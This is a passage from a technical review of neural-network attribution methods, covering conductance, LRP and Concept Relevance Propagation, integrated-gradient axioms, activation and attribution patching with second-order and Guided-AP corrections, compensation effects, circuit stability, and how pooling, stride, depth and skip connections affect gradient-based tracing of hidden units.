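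Averaging along a line may not always be worth the extra computing time. In a small digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from baseline, reset them to baseline, and compared the change in the output with the units' total score. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was about 255 for conductance, for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and for a single gradient times the difference from baseline. DeepLIFT's default settings, which use a more complicated rule in the fully connected layers, cut it to 146. Conductance with 10 steps took 564 seconds and the other methods took about 15 seconds, although better batching would narrow the gap. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from the single gradient's good result, because that method remains vulnerable to saturation.

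On a larger image classifier, ResNet-152, Lundstrom and colleagues averaged each unit's conductance over the training images and then removed units in order of this average. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest units first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing the lowest first preserved it better than removing units in random order. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference. They suggest that importance is spread evenly there.

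### When the target is a hidden unit

All of these tests were of explanations for an output, but the formulas also work when $u$ replaces $F$. This replacement changes the starting value and therefore what the total means.

Gradient times activation and LRP start from the target's activation. If the target is off, every score is zero, so neither method can show why it is off. Starting from the sum before the target's ReLU solves this. For example, $u$ is off when $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ because its sum is −1, all of which comes from $h_3$.

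DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and conductance divide the difference $u - \bar{u}$, so they can explain a unit that is silent on the input if it was active on the baseline. For a classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues justify the baseline by arguing that an image with no information gives an output close to zero, so the difference is nearly the whole output. That argument is weaker for a hidden unit, because its bias may leave it active on a black image, and some units may even respond to darkness. The scores explain only the difference, which can be small or negative even when the activation is large. Anyone using these methods on a hidden unit should therefore check $\bar{u}$ before interpreting the scores.

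The baseline can be an image or a set of values assigned directly to an earlier layer. A baseline image gives each earlier unit a value that the network actually produces, and conductance uses only such values along the whole line from the baseline image to the input image. Setting an earlier layer to zero is simpler and treats "off" as the absence of a feature, but there may be no image that turns off every unit in that layer.

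### Concept Relevance Propagation

Most of the methods so far give each earlier unit a score but don't show the route between it and the target. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extends LRP to show this route. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) runs an LRP backward pass but blocks the relevance at every channel in a layer except the chosen ones, so earlier units receive only the relevance that passed through those channels.

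The relevance that a channel $j$ passes to a channel $i$ in the layer beneath is the sum over all pairs of positions, $p$ in the upper layer and $q$ in the lower:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} \frac{z_{(q,i)(p,j)}}{z_{(p,j)}}\,R_{(p,j)}$$

In the small network, $a_1$ receives a relevance of 4 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_3$. Its overall score of 3 is the sum of the two, so the score alone doesn't show that they have opposite signs.

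Achtibat and colleagues repeat the step over several layers to draw a graph of how a channel depends on the channels below it. They use the example of channel 102 in a late layer of VGG-16, which they label "animal on branch" after looking at images for which it was highly relevant. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, the channel's relevance came partly from channels that they label as horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

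This is close to tracing a hidden unit back to earlier units, but the relevance starts at the class score, so the graph explains the channel's part in the classification and not its activation. This changes very little for a single unit, because the rule divides the unit's relevance in fixed proportions, and starting at the class score only rescales the shares or flips their signs. It matters more for a whole channel, because positions that the classifier relied on count for more than positions where the channel was merely active. Starting the LRP pass at the channel would explain the activation itself.

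In the main evaluation of CRP, Achtibat and colleagues asked people to judge from explanations whether a black border around an image had affected a classifier's prediction. They trained one classifier to rely on the border and another to ignore it, and tested each explanation method with 25 participants. With CRP and example images, participants recognized 89.1% of the cases where the border mattered and 72.6% of those where it didn't. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map, came second with 74.9% and 52.6%, and integrated gradients was near chance. Participants nevertheless rated CRP's explanations the least clear.

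The study shows that splitting relevance by channel helps people understand what a classifier relied on. It doesn't test the graphs, because nobody changed the lower channels and checked whether channel 102 responded as its graph implied.

Recent work has extended the bookkeeping more than the testing:

- *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) treats relevance like probability. A chain of units, one per layer, has a joint relevance, and summing over the layers in between gives the relevance of a pair of units or a single unit.
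- *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) splits each channel's relevance by the part of the image that it came from. In pictures of animals, the ten leading channels for the head and the ten for the body typically had only three in common.
- *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to a convolutional network that reads DNA, to find which bases feed a given filter on the way to a prediction for a cell type.

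All three start from an output. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) describes a related approach that uses gradients instead of relevance. A gradient sums over paths, so it doesn't show whether a few of them dominate. Taking the maximum instead of adding finds the single strongest path, in time proportional to the number of connections. For $a_1$ in the small network, that is the path through $h_1$.

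### Does the right total mean the right shares?

It is easy to get the total right, and rules that do so can still give very different scores. The epsilon rule gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ scores of 3 and −2.5, while the positive-weight rule gives them 0.5 and 0, and both pairs add up to 0.5. Leino and colleagues see no reason to demand completeness. They note that game theory has two established measures of a player's power, that the players' scores add up to the total under only one of them, and that the right choice depends on how independent the players are.

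Defenders of integrated gradients reply that it satisfies other axioms too. An input that the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero. If a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. Unlike those of LRP or DeepLIFT, the scores also depend only on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it. The original paper claimed that only methods that average gradients along a path could meet the main axioms.

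Lundstrom and colleagues show that this claim is false. Its proof came from cost-sharing theory, which assumes that more demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. These assumptions don't hold for neural networks. Adding one more axiom repairs the result. It requires that no score be negative if the function never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. Every method that meets all the axioms is then an average over paths that never double back, at least for smooth networks and, with a further condition, for ReLU networks. Conductance can fall outside this family, because a hidden unit may rise and then fall as the input moves along its line from the baseline.

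Even so, the axioms leave a lot of room. Starting from zero in the small network, one permitted path raises $a_2$ first and then $a_1$:

| Route from (0, 0) to (2, 1) | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 3 | −2.5 |
| $a_1$ first, then $a_2$ | 3 | −2.5 |
| $a_2$ first, then $a_1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two orders | 1.5 | −1 |

Requiring symmetry rules out a fixed order but still allows averaging the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley–Shubik method. This method meets the same axioms as integrated gradients but requires too much computation for large networks. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, other researchers have found paths besides the straight line that satisfy all the original axioms and are easy to compute.

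Axioms can also lead to a different kind of score. Leino and colleagues prove that internal influence is the only measure that satisfies their list of axioms. The first axiom requires an input's score in a linear model to equal its coefficient. Completeness with a zero baseline would instead require the scores to add up to the output, as coefficients times values do. Choosing the axioms therefore already means choosing between sensitivity and contribution, and the proofs can't settle which one a reader should want.

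Ancona and colleagues prove that unless a network behaves linearly, none of the methods they study can assign scores that add up, for every group of inputs, to the effect of removing that group. Choosing different axioms does not remove this limit, as the small network shows. To match the effects of removing each unit alone, $a_1$ should score 0 and $a_2$ should score −2.5. But removing both lowers $u$ by 0.5, so the two scores should add up to 0.5, and no pair of numbers meets all three conditions.

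## Do the scores match what happens when an earlier unit is changed?

No set of scores can match the effect of removing every possible group of earlier units. A weaker requirement is that each score match the effect of changing its unit alone, which anyone can check by changing the unit and running the network again.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching measures the effect directly. It needs two inputs, the actual input $x$ and a contrasting input $x'$, such as the same sentence with a different name. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs it on $x$ again with unit $i$'s activation $a_i$ replaced by its value $a_i'$ from the other run. The network recomputes everything above unit $i$, and the effect is the change in the target:

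$$\Delta_i = u(x;\ a_i \leftarrow a_i') - u(x)$$

Attribution patching estimates the same change from the gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial a_i}$$

In language models, researchers usually replace $u$ with an output score, often the difference between the logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) of two possible next words, but neither formula requires this. *The Hydra Effect* defines the effect of changing one variable in a network on any other, so the target can be a hidden unit as long as it lies above the patched one.

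When the replacement value is zero, the attribution patching estimate is $-a_i\,\partial u/\partial a_i$, which is the gradient times activation score with its sign reversed. The score of 3 for $a_1$ in the small network therefore corresponds to an estimated drop of 3 in $u$ when $a_1$ is set to zero.

Activation patching needs a new forward pass for every earlier unit, while attribution patching scores them all with one backward pass. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed both methods on Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 14,336 neurons in each layer they studied. Activation patching every neuron in a layer took 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task, while attribution patching took about 0.3 seconds.

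When the targets are hidden units, activation patching may take less compute than backpropagation to find how a few earlier units affect thousands of later ones. One patched forward pass gives the effect of a single earlier unit on every later unit, whereas a backward pass covers every earlier unit but only one target.

### Why the estimate fails for $a_1$

With a replacement value of zero, attribution patching gives the exact effects of $a_2$ and $h_3$ in the small network. It overstates the effect of $h_1$ because $u$ can't go below zero. It fails completely for $a_1$, since removing $a_1$ leaves $u$ unchanged.

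The reason is that the gradient changes twice as $a_1$ falls from 2 to 0:

| Range of $a_1$ | Gradient of $u$ | Change in $u$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 1.67 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.67 to 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33 to 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Attribution patching applies the first gradient to the whole distance. Integrating the gradient along the path of $a_1$ alone gives the exact effect:

$$\int_{2}^{0}\frac{\partial u}{\partial a_1}\,da_1 = -0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 0$$

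This always works if the integration is fine enough, but each earlier unit needs its own series of backward passes. Patching the unit gives the same answer with one forward pass.

EAP-IG is a cheaper compromise that is common in work on language models. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections, or edges, between a model's components. EAP multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving end. EAP-IG replaces that single gradient with an average over $m$ points between the two inputs. For a single unit, the estimate is

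$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial u}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{x + \frac{k}{m}(x' - x)}$$

The same $m$ backward passes are used to score every unit, because all the units move together from their values on one input to their values on the other. As a result, the average gradient no longer describes what happens when one unit moves alone. If the contrasting input in the small network is $a_1 = a_2 = 0$, the gradient for $a_1$ stays at 1.5 until the very end of the path, so EAP-IG gives the same wrong prediction, a fall of 3. If it is instead $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$, only $a_1$ moves, and EAP-IG approaches the correct answer as $m$ grows.

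### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat the problem as one of curvature. Most of their components are attention heads, which together make up an attention layer in a transformer. A head outputs a list of numbers, so its activation $a$ and the change $\delta = a' - a$ are vectors. The error of attribution patching splits into two parts:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

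The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the component changes. The remainder $\Phi$ contains the higher-order terms and, for a smooth function, shrinks with the cube of the size of $\delta$.

The first part is cheap to compute because it doesn't need the whole matrix. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second one differentiates the product of the gradient and $\delta$. Adding the result to the original estimate gives the corrected one. Zhang and Wang also use it for a reliability score,

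$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

which compares the missing second-order term with the estimate. A score near zero suggests that the estimate is safe, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

If $\delta$ is large, the remainder can dominate and the correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the second-order term at the start of each one:

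$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla u(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

This second-order information doesn't help in the small network. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the corners, where they don't exist. The correction for $a_1$ is therefore zero, and the estimate stays at −3. The reliability score is also zero, which indicates a fully reliable estimate even though this one is the worst in the network.

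Taking more steps helps, but only because it samples more gradients. With $K$ steps, the estimate is $-3/K$, so ten steps still predict a fall of 0.3. For smooth functions, the error bound shrinks as $1/K^2$ instead. A convolutional network with only convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling would have the same problem as the small network.

### Results in language models

The second-order term can be useful in language models because they contain smooth nonlinearities. Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, using models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters from five families. The target was always an output score, the log-probability of the correct next word.

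One task was indirect-object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Another was "greater-than", in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The third was recalling facts. The errors below are for the five components with the largest true effects and are given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

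| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41% | 0.62% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
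| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

The first and last rows show the best and worst results for plain attribution patching. An error of 69% on the components that matter most makes the size of a score nearly useless. On IOI, the five-step correction removed most of the error in three of the four models shown. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for the approximation.

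The correction did little for factual recall. It is unclear whether curvature is the main problem there, because some of the error doesn't behave as error from curvature should. Integrating the gradient along each head's own path should converge on the exact effect as points are added, but on IOI in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 points and about 18.5% with 35. Part of the reported error may come from a mismatch between the estimates and the reference measurements.

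The correction can change which components look important. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words ranks 7th on IOI by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's reliability score of 1.32 clearly indicated that this estimate was unreliable, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

The score also gives many false positives. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

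### Does the error come from the downstream network?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch rather than from the nonlinearity of the patched component. For neurons patched at the input to their own nonlinearity $f$, the curvature of the output score was 2 to 66 times larger than that of $f$ alone, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based only on the curvature of $f$ left errors above 750%.

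This comparison is less decisive than it looks. If $z$ is the neuron's input, $a = f(z)$ its activation and $M$ the output score, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a^2}$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own nonlinearity and the second from the network above it. Zhang and Wang compared the left side with $f''(z)$, which they did not multiply by the gradient $\partial M/\partial a$. That gradient varies from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be low even if the first term were larger than the second.

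Zhang and Wang also found that the correction reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons patched before their nonlinearity but by only 2–7% for neurons patched after it, which suggests that the neuron's own nonlinearity matters a good deal. They attribute the small gains to the network being nearly linear after that point.

This dispute matters less for tracing a unit's activation than the 2–7% figure does. Patching a unit's activation replaces its output, so any nonlinearity that causes an error must come later in the network. In the small network, for example, the corners that cause the gradient's error for $a_1$ are at $h_1$, $h_2$ and $u$. The small gain for neurons patched after their nonlinearity suggests that second-order corrections help little for such units.

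### Measuring a few units exactly

The corrections can also take more computation than patching the units directly. The one-step correction takes two backward passes per component, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. In one timing by Zhang and colleagues, a single Hessian calculation took about as long as 15 exact patches, although only the patches ran in batches.

They also compared several ways of improving the estimates for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The figures below are for IOI, with the logit difference between the right and wrong names as the target. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

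| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exactly patching the entire layer, so there seems to be little reason to use it on neurons when exact patching is available.

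Plain attribution patching was already accurate here, with an error of 1.5%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the errors of 7% to 69% above, which cover only the five largest effects and come mostly from attention heads. Still, it suggests that attribution patching can work much better on individual neurons than its results on heads imply.

Guided-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses exact measurements to correct the estimates that it doesn't check. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

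1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, sampled evenly from the smallest to the largest estimates.
3. Take the median error of the sample and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Spend the remaining 192 measurements on the largest estimates.

The correction works because the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject-verb agreement, and 26% on factual recall, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The median has to come from a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues computed it from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

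The gain is mostly in the sizes of the scores, because adding the same number to all the unmeasured estimates doesn't change their order from most positive to most negative. Both methods also found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Patching the top candidates is probably enough for someone who only wants to rank neurons.

When the analysis covers many prompts, a component's error on earlier prompts can help correct its estimated average effect on later ones. This correction reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% for attention heads on factual recall, but increased it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical.

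All of these tests used output scores as the target, but the single-prompt procedure also works unchanged for a hidden unit. It should also take less compute, because each patched run can stop once it reaches that unit.

### When other units compensate

When a unit is patched, other units can compensate. The exact effect of the patch, which has served as the right answer so far, can therefore be a poor measure of how much the patched unit contributed before the change.

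*The Hydra Effect* measures this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. The target was the logit of the model's preferred next word. For each prompt, the researchers replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then compared how much each later layer added to the logit before and after the change.

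In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a middle layer that added 10 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 3.

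The model had backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and so would encourage backups to form. One conjecture in the paper is that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would have a similar effect.

A toy example from the paper shows why ablation alone can't settle what a unit was doing. Suppose an earlier unit $x$ copies an input $s$, and the target is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the response of other units. Two versions of $f$ give the same ablation result:

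- *Backup:* $f$ is zero as long as $x = s$, but becomes $s$ if $x$ takes any other value. The target equals $s$ whether or not $x$ is intact.
- *Erasure:* $f$ is always $-x$. The target is always zero.

Setting $x$ to zero leaves the target's value unchanged both when $x$ has a backup and when its contribution is later erased. In the intact network, however, $x$ supplies the target's whole value in the first case and none of it in the second.

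Holding the other units fixed can reveal the difference. In the small network, removing $a_1$ lowers $u$ to zero if $h_2$ is held off. So $u$ depends on $a_1$, but the dependence is masked when $h_2$ can turn on.

An attribution score and an ablation can disagree for at least two reasons. The gradient may have poorly predicted the effect of a large change, or the network may have compensated for the ablation. Recording the units between the two layers during the ablated run helps to tell which happened.

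It is an open question whether hidden units are protected in the same way, and the paper raises this question for learned features. If the target is close to the ablated unit, fewer layers can compensate. Compensation is still possible, since the compensating layer in the example was only two attention layers above the one removed.

### Do the rankings hold from one prompt to the next?

Even an exactly measured effect is specific to one input and one replacement value. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much edge scores vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. The ratio of each edge's standard deviation to the size of its average effect was about 0.5 for exact patching and often above 1 for edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores varied less in absolute terms, but the ratio was higher because their averages were smaller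 by an even larger factor.

High variation between prompts is a problem for explaining a whole task with one list of edges, but not necessarily for explaining a unit's response to one input, because the causes may really differ from input to input.

Some of the variation seems to reflect real differences in what the model does. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scored more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B as it added two numbers, for each of 64 combinations of number lengths, and compared how the scores ranked the edges. Linking the combinations whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Problems that put the longer number first were in a different group from those that put it second, and the model's accuracy on the two kinds also differed, in some cases by more than 20%.

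Méloux and colleagues then studied the small sets of edges that these methods produce, usually called circuits, which supposedly carry out a task. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with output scores as targets. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges found in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1.

| What changed | Average overlap |
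| --- | --- |
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest treating a circuit as stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets, a standard most of these circuits would not meet.

Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect. For the greater-than task in one Llama model, changing how EAP-IG replaced activations and combined scores across prompts reduced the overlap with a reference circuit to 0.086. This low figure partly reflects the circuits' small sizes. One had 10 edges and the other 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36, but they shared only three edges. Both circuits reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, so that test is no basis for preferring either.

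The highest-scoring neurons vary more between examples of a task than the highest-scoring larger components do. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five language models. For each example, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores, and they defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. The circuit typically contained 88.6% of the components kept for a single example when the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers that contain a transformer's neurons), but 3.9% when they were single neurons.

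The lists of heads and blocks were stable partly because they were generic. Removing one task's circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, since removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's. A ranking of large components can therefore look reliable across prompts but be of little use in explaining the model's behaviour on a particular task. Both experiments traced the model's answer rather than a hidden unit's activation, but the neuron result is a reason not to assume that the earlier neurons behind a hidden unit's response to one input will also explain its response to another.

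Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with RelP on the same examples, so differences between prompts can't explain any disagreement. RelP replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a signal from LRP. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. We can't tell from the correlation which method is closer to the truth, but patching the components on which they disagree most would test this with little compute.

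## Which features of a convolutional network make the tracing succeed or fail?

How well a score predicts a measured effect depends partly on which layers the backward signal crosses. For example, Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvnet for networks with max-pooling and ReLUs, and it fails in deeper networks without pooling.

### Pooling

Springenberg and colleagues saw this failure in an ImageNet classifier with twelve convolutional layers and no max-pooling. Four of the layers used a stride of more than 1 to shrink the feature maps instead. The network's top-1 error was 41.2%, close to the 40.7% that Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported, so it had lost little accuracy without pooling.

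The deconvnet produced clear patterns for units in the first three layers, even without switches, and failed only for the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues explain that units in higher layers respond to many different patterns, so no single picture can represent them and the trace needs information from a particular image. Guided backpropagation, which gets this information from its forward mask, gave clear pictures for hidden units in the sixth and ninth layers.

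"Striving for Simplicity" replaced the network's strides with 2×2 max-pooling after training to give the deconvnet switches. It then traced the strongest activations in the last convolutional layer and the class-score layer. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding the pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so the paper also compared the methods on a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

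These comparisons are weak evidence about tracing hidden units. Springenberg and colleagues again judged the results by eye. The last convolutional layer has one channel per class, so the targets were effectively outputs, and guided backpropagation's clear pictures may depend more on the image than on the target.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a simpler reason for the deconvnet's failure. As in the small network, nothing in the deconvnet's backward pass depends on the image when there is no unpooling. The paper demonstrates this on a handwritten-digit classifier without pooling. When the digit was slightly rotated, the LRP scores for the class output rotated with it, but the deconvnet's scores stayed where they were.

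The deconvnet can be of some use in networks with pooling. Samek and colleagues tested it on such networks, using 5,040 images from each of three datasets. They replaced the regions that each method scored highest with random pixels and measured how far the class score fell. It fell most for LRP, which several of them had helped to invent. The deconvnet came second and the size of the gradient third.

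Max-pooling causes a different problem because the gradient can overstate the effect of removing a unit. The pooling region from earlier has activations 0.3, 2.1, 0 and 0.7. The gradient of the pooled value is 1 for the unit at 2.1, which predicts a fall of 2.1 if that unit is set to zero. The actual fall is 1.4, because the unit at 0.7 becomes the new maximum. Neighbouring units in a feature map often have similar activations, so the second-largest activation may be close to the largest and the true effect very small.

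### Stride

Many newer networks shrink their feature maps with stride-2 convolutions. Suppose such a layer has a 3×3 filter whose weights are all 1. Away from the edges, the filter covers some positions once, some twice and some four times as it moves. If every output receives a signal of 1, the four positions in each 2×2 block get scores of 1, 2, 2 and 4, even though the weights are equal.

*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) attributes the checkerboard pattern in the scores to the transposed convolution that computes the gradient of a strided layer. The extreme case is a 1×1 filter with a stride of 2, which ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a layer uses only a quarter of the positions in its input, so the other three quarters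 receive no gradient through it.

Max-pooling has a similar effect, because it sends the whole signal to one position in each region. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced a classifier's prediction backwards and measured how much of the gradient at each layer was fine detail (high spatial frequencies). In VGG-16, which shrinks its feature maps only by max-pooling, the amount of fine detail jumped at each pooling layer. It was much lower with average-pooling, which spreads the signal evenly over the region. An untrained VGG-16 showed similar jumps, so they come from the architecture rather than from training.

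Muzellec and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-50, but there they replaced both the strided convolutions and the max-pooling, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Fine detail in a gradient can be accurate. In the 3×3 example, a small change at a position the filter covers four times has four times the effect of the same change at a position it covers once. Smoothing the scores hides this difference.

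*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the pattern. It scored units in hidden layers, which few studies do, although the target was again an output. *Insertion* tracks the probability of the class as pixels are added to a blurred image, highest-scoring first, so higher is better. *Deletion* tracks it as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better. The last two columns show the relative change in these measures for DeepLIFT, averaged over hidden layers and three ImageNet classifiers.

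| Remedy | Reduction in roughness of gradient maps | ResNet-34 accuracy (73.3% before) | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a smoother substitute for each strided layer | 12.6% | 73.1% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Average each strided layer's gradient over four small shifts | 19.5% | 73.3% | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Average each strided layer's output over four small shifts of its input | 21.8% | 53.3% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

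All three remedies made the maps smoother but the deletion scores worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on some positions more than others because of its strides, in which case the rough maps were correct.

Muzellec and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of the gradient at the pixels, with a similar outcome. In a version of the test that fills removed pixels with noise, filtering the plain gradient on ResNet-50 raised the insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but also raised the deletion score slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. They count this as an improvement because their main measure is insertion minus deletion.

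Smoothing seems to help find the region a network relies on, but not the individual positions it relies on most, so it probably won't help much with ranking single units. If only the channels matter, adding up each channel's scores over all positions avoids most of the problem without changing the gradient.

Stopping the trace at a hidden layer instead of the pixels may also help. Herdt and colleagues compared the best score from any hidden layer with the score at the pixels, and the hidden-layer score was better in six of eight comparisons. However, the hidden layers had an advantage because there were many to choose from.

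### Depth

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the gradients of a deep ReLU network with random weights can be almost unrelated for two different inputs. They first showed this with networks that take in one number and output another, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise.

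Their theory explains this by counting paths. Assume that each input turns on half of the units in a layer, and that two inputs have half of those units in common. A path that is active for one input then has a one-in-two chance at each layer of being active for the other. For a unit $L$ layers below the output, the correlation between the two gradients is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

After ten layers it is about 0.001.

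The theorem is about the gradient of the network's summed outputs with respect to a hidden unit. The same counting should apply if the target is a hidden unit $L$ layers up, since the counting depends only on the layers in between.

A shattered gradient is still the correct derivative at the input where it is computed, but it may become inaccurate after a very small change to that input. A ranking of units many layers below the target on one image also may not apply to a similar image. Both problems should be milder if the target is only a few layers above the ranked units.

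It is unclear how far this applies to trained networks, because Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks before training and expect training to reduce the shattering. Muzellec and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a trained ResNet-50. They added noise to images and measured how far the scores for the class output moved. The distance was 0.67 for the plain gradient and 0.22 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image and took about 60 times as long.

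### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Networks built from blocks of this kind, such as ResNets, are called residual networks. If $F_l$ is what the layers inside a block compute, then

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + F_l(x_{l-1}), \qquad \frac{\partial x_l}{\partial x_{l-1}} = I + J_{F_l}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, which links each unit with a weight of 1 to the unit in the same channel and position one block later. The signal also passes through the layers inside each block, so a trace through $L$ blocks follows $2^L$ routes, one of which uses only skip connections.

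These direct paths slow the shattering, because they are active for every input. In a simple residual network, half the variance that each block passes down comes through the skip connection and is the same for both inputs. The other half comes through the block's ReLUs, where the two inputs share only half. The correlation therefore falls by a factor of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{3}{4}$ per block:

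$$\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^L$$

After ten blocks the correlation is 0.06, higher than 0.001 but still low. Adding batch normalization and multiplying each block's output by a constant $\beta$ before the addition slows the decay to roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$.

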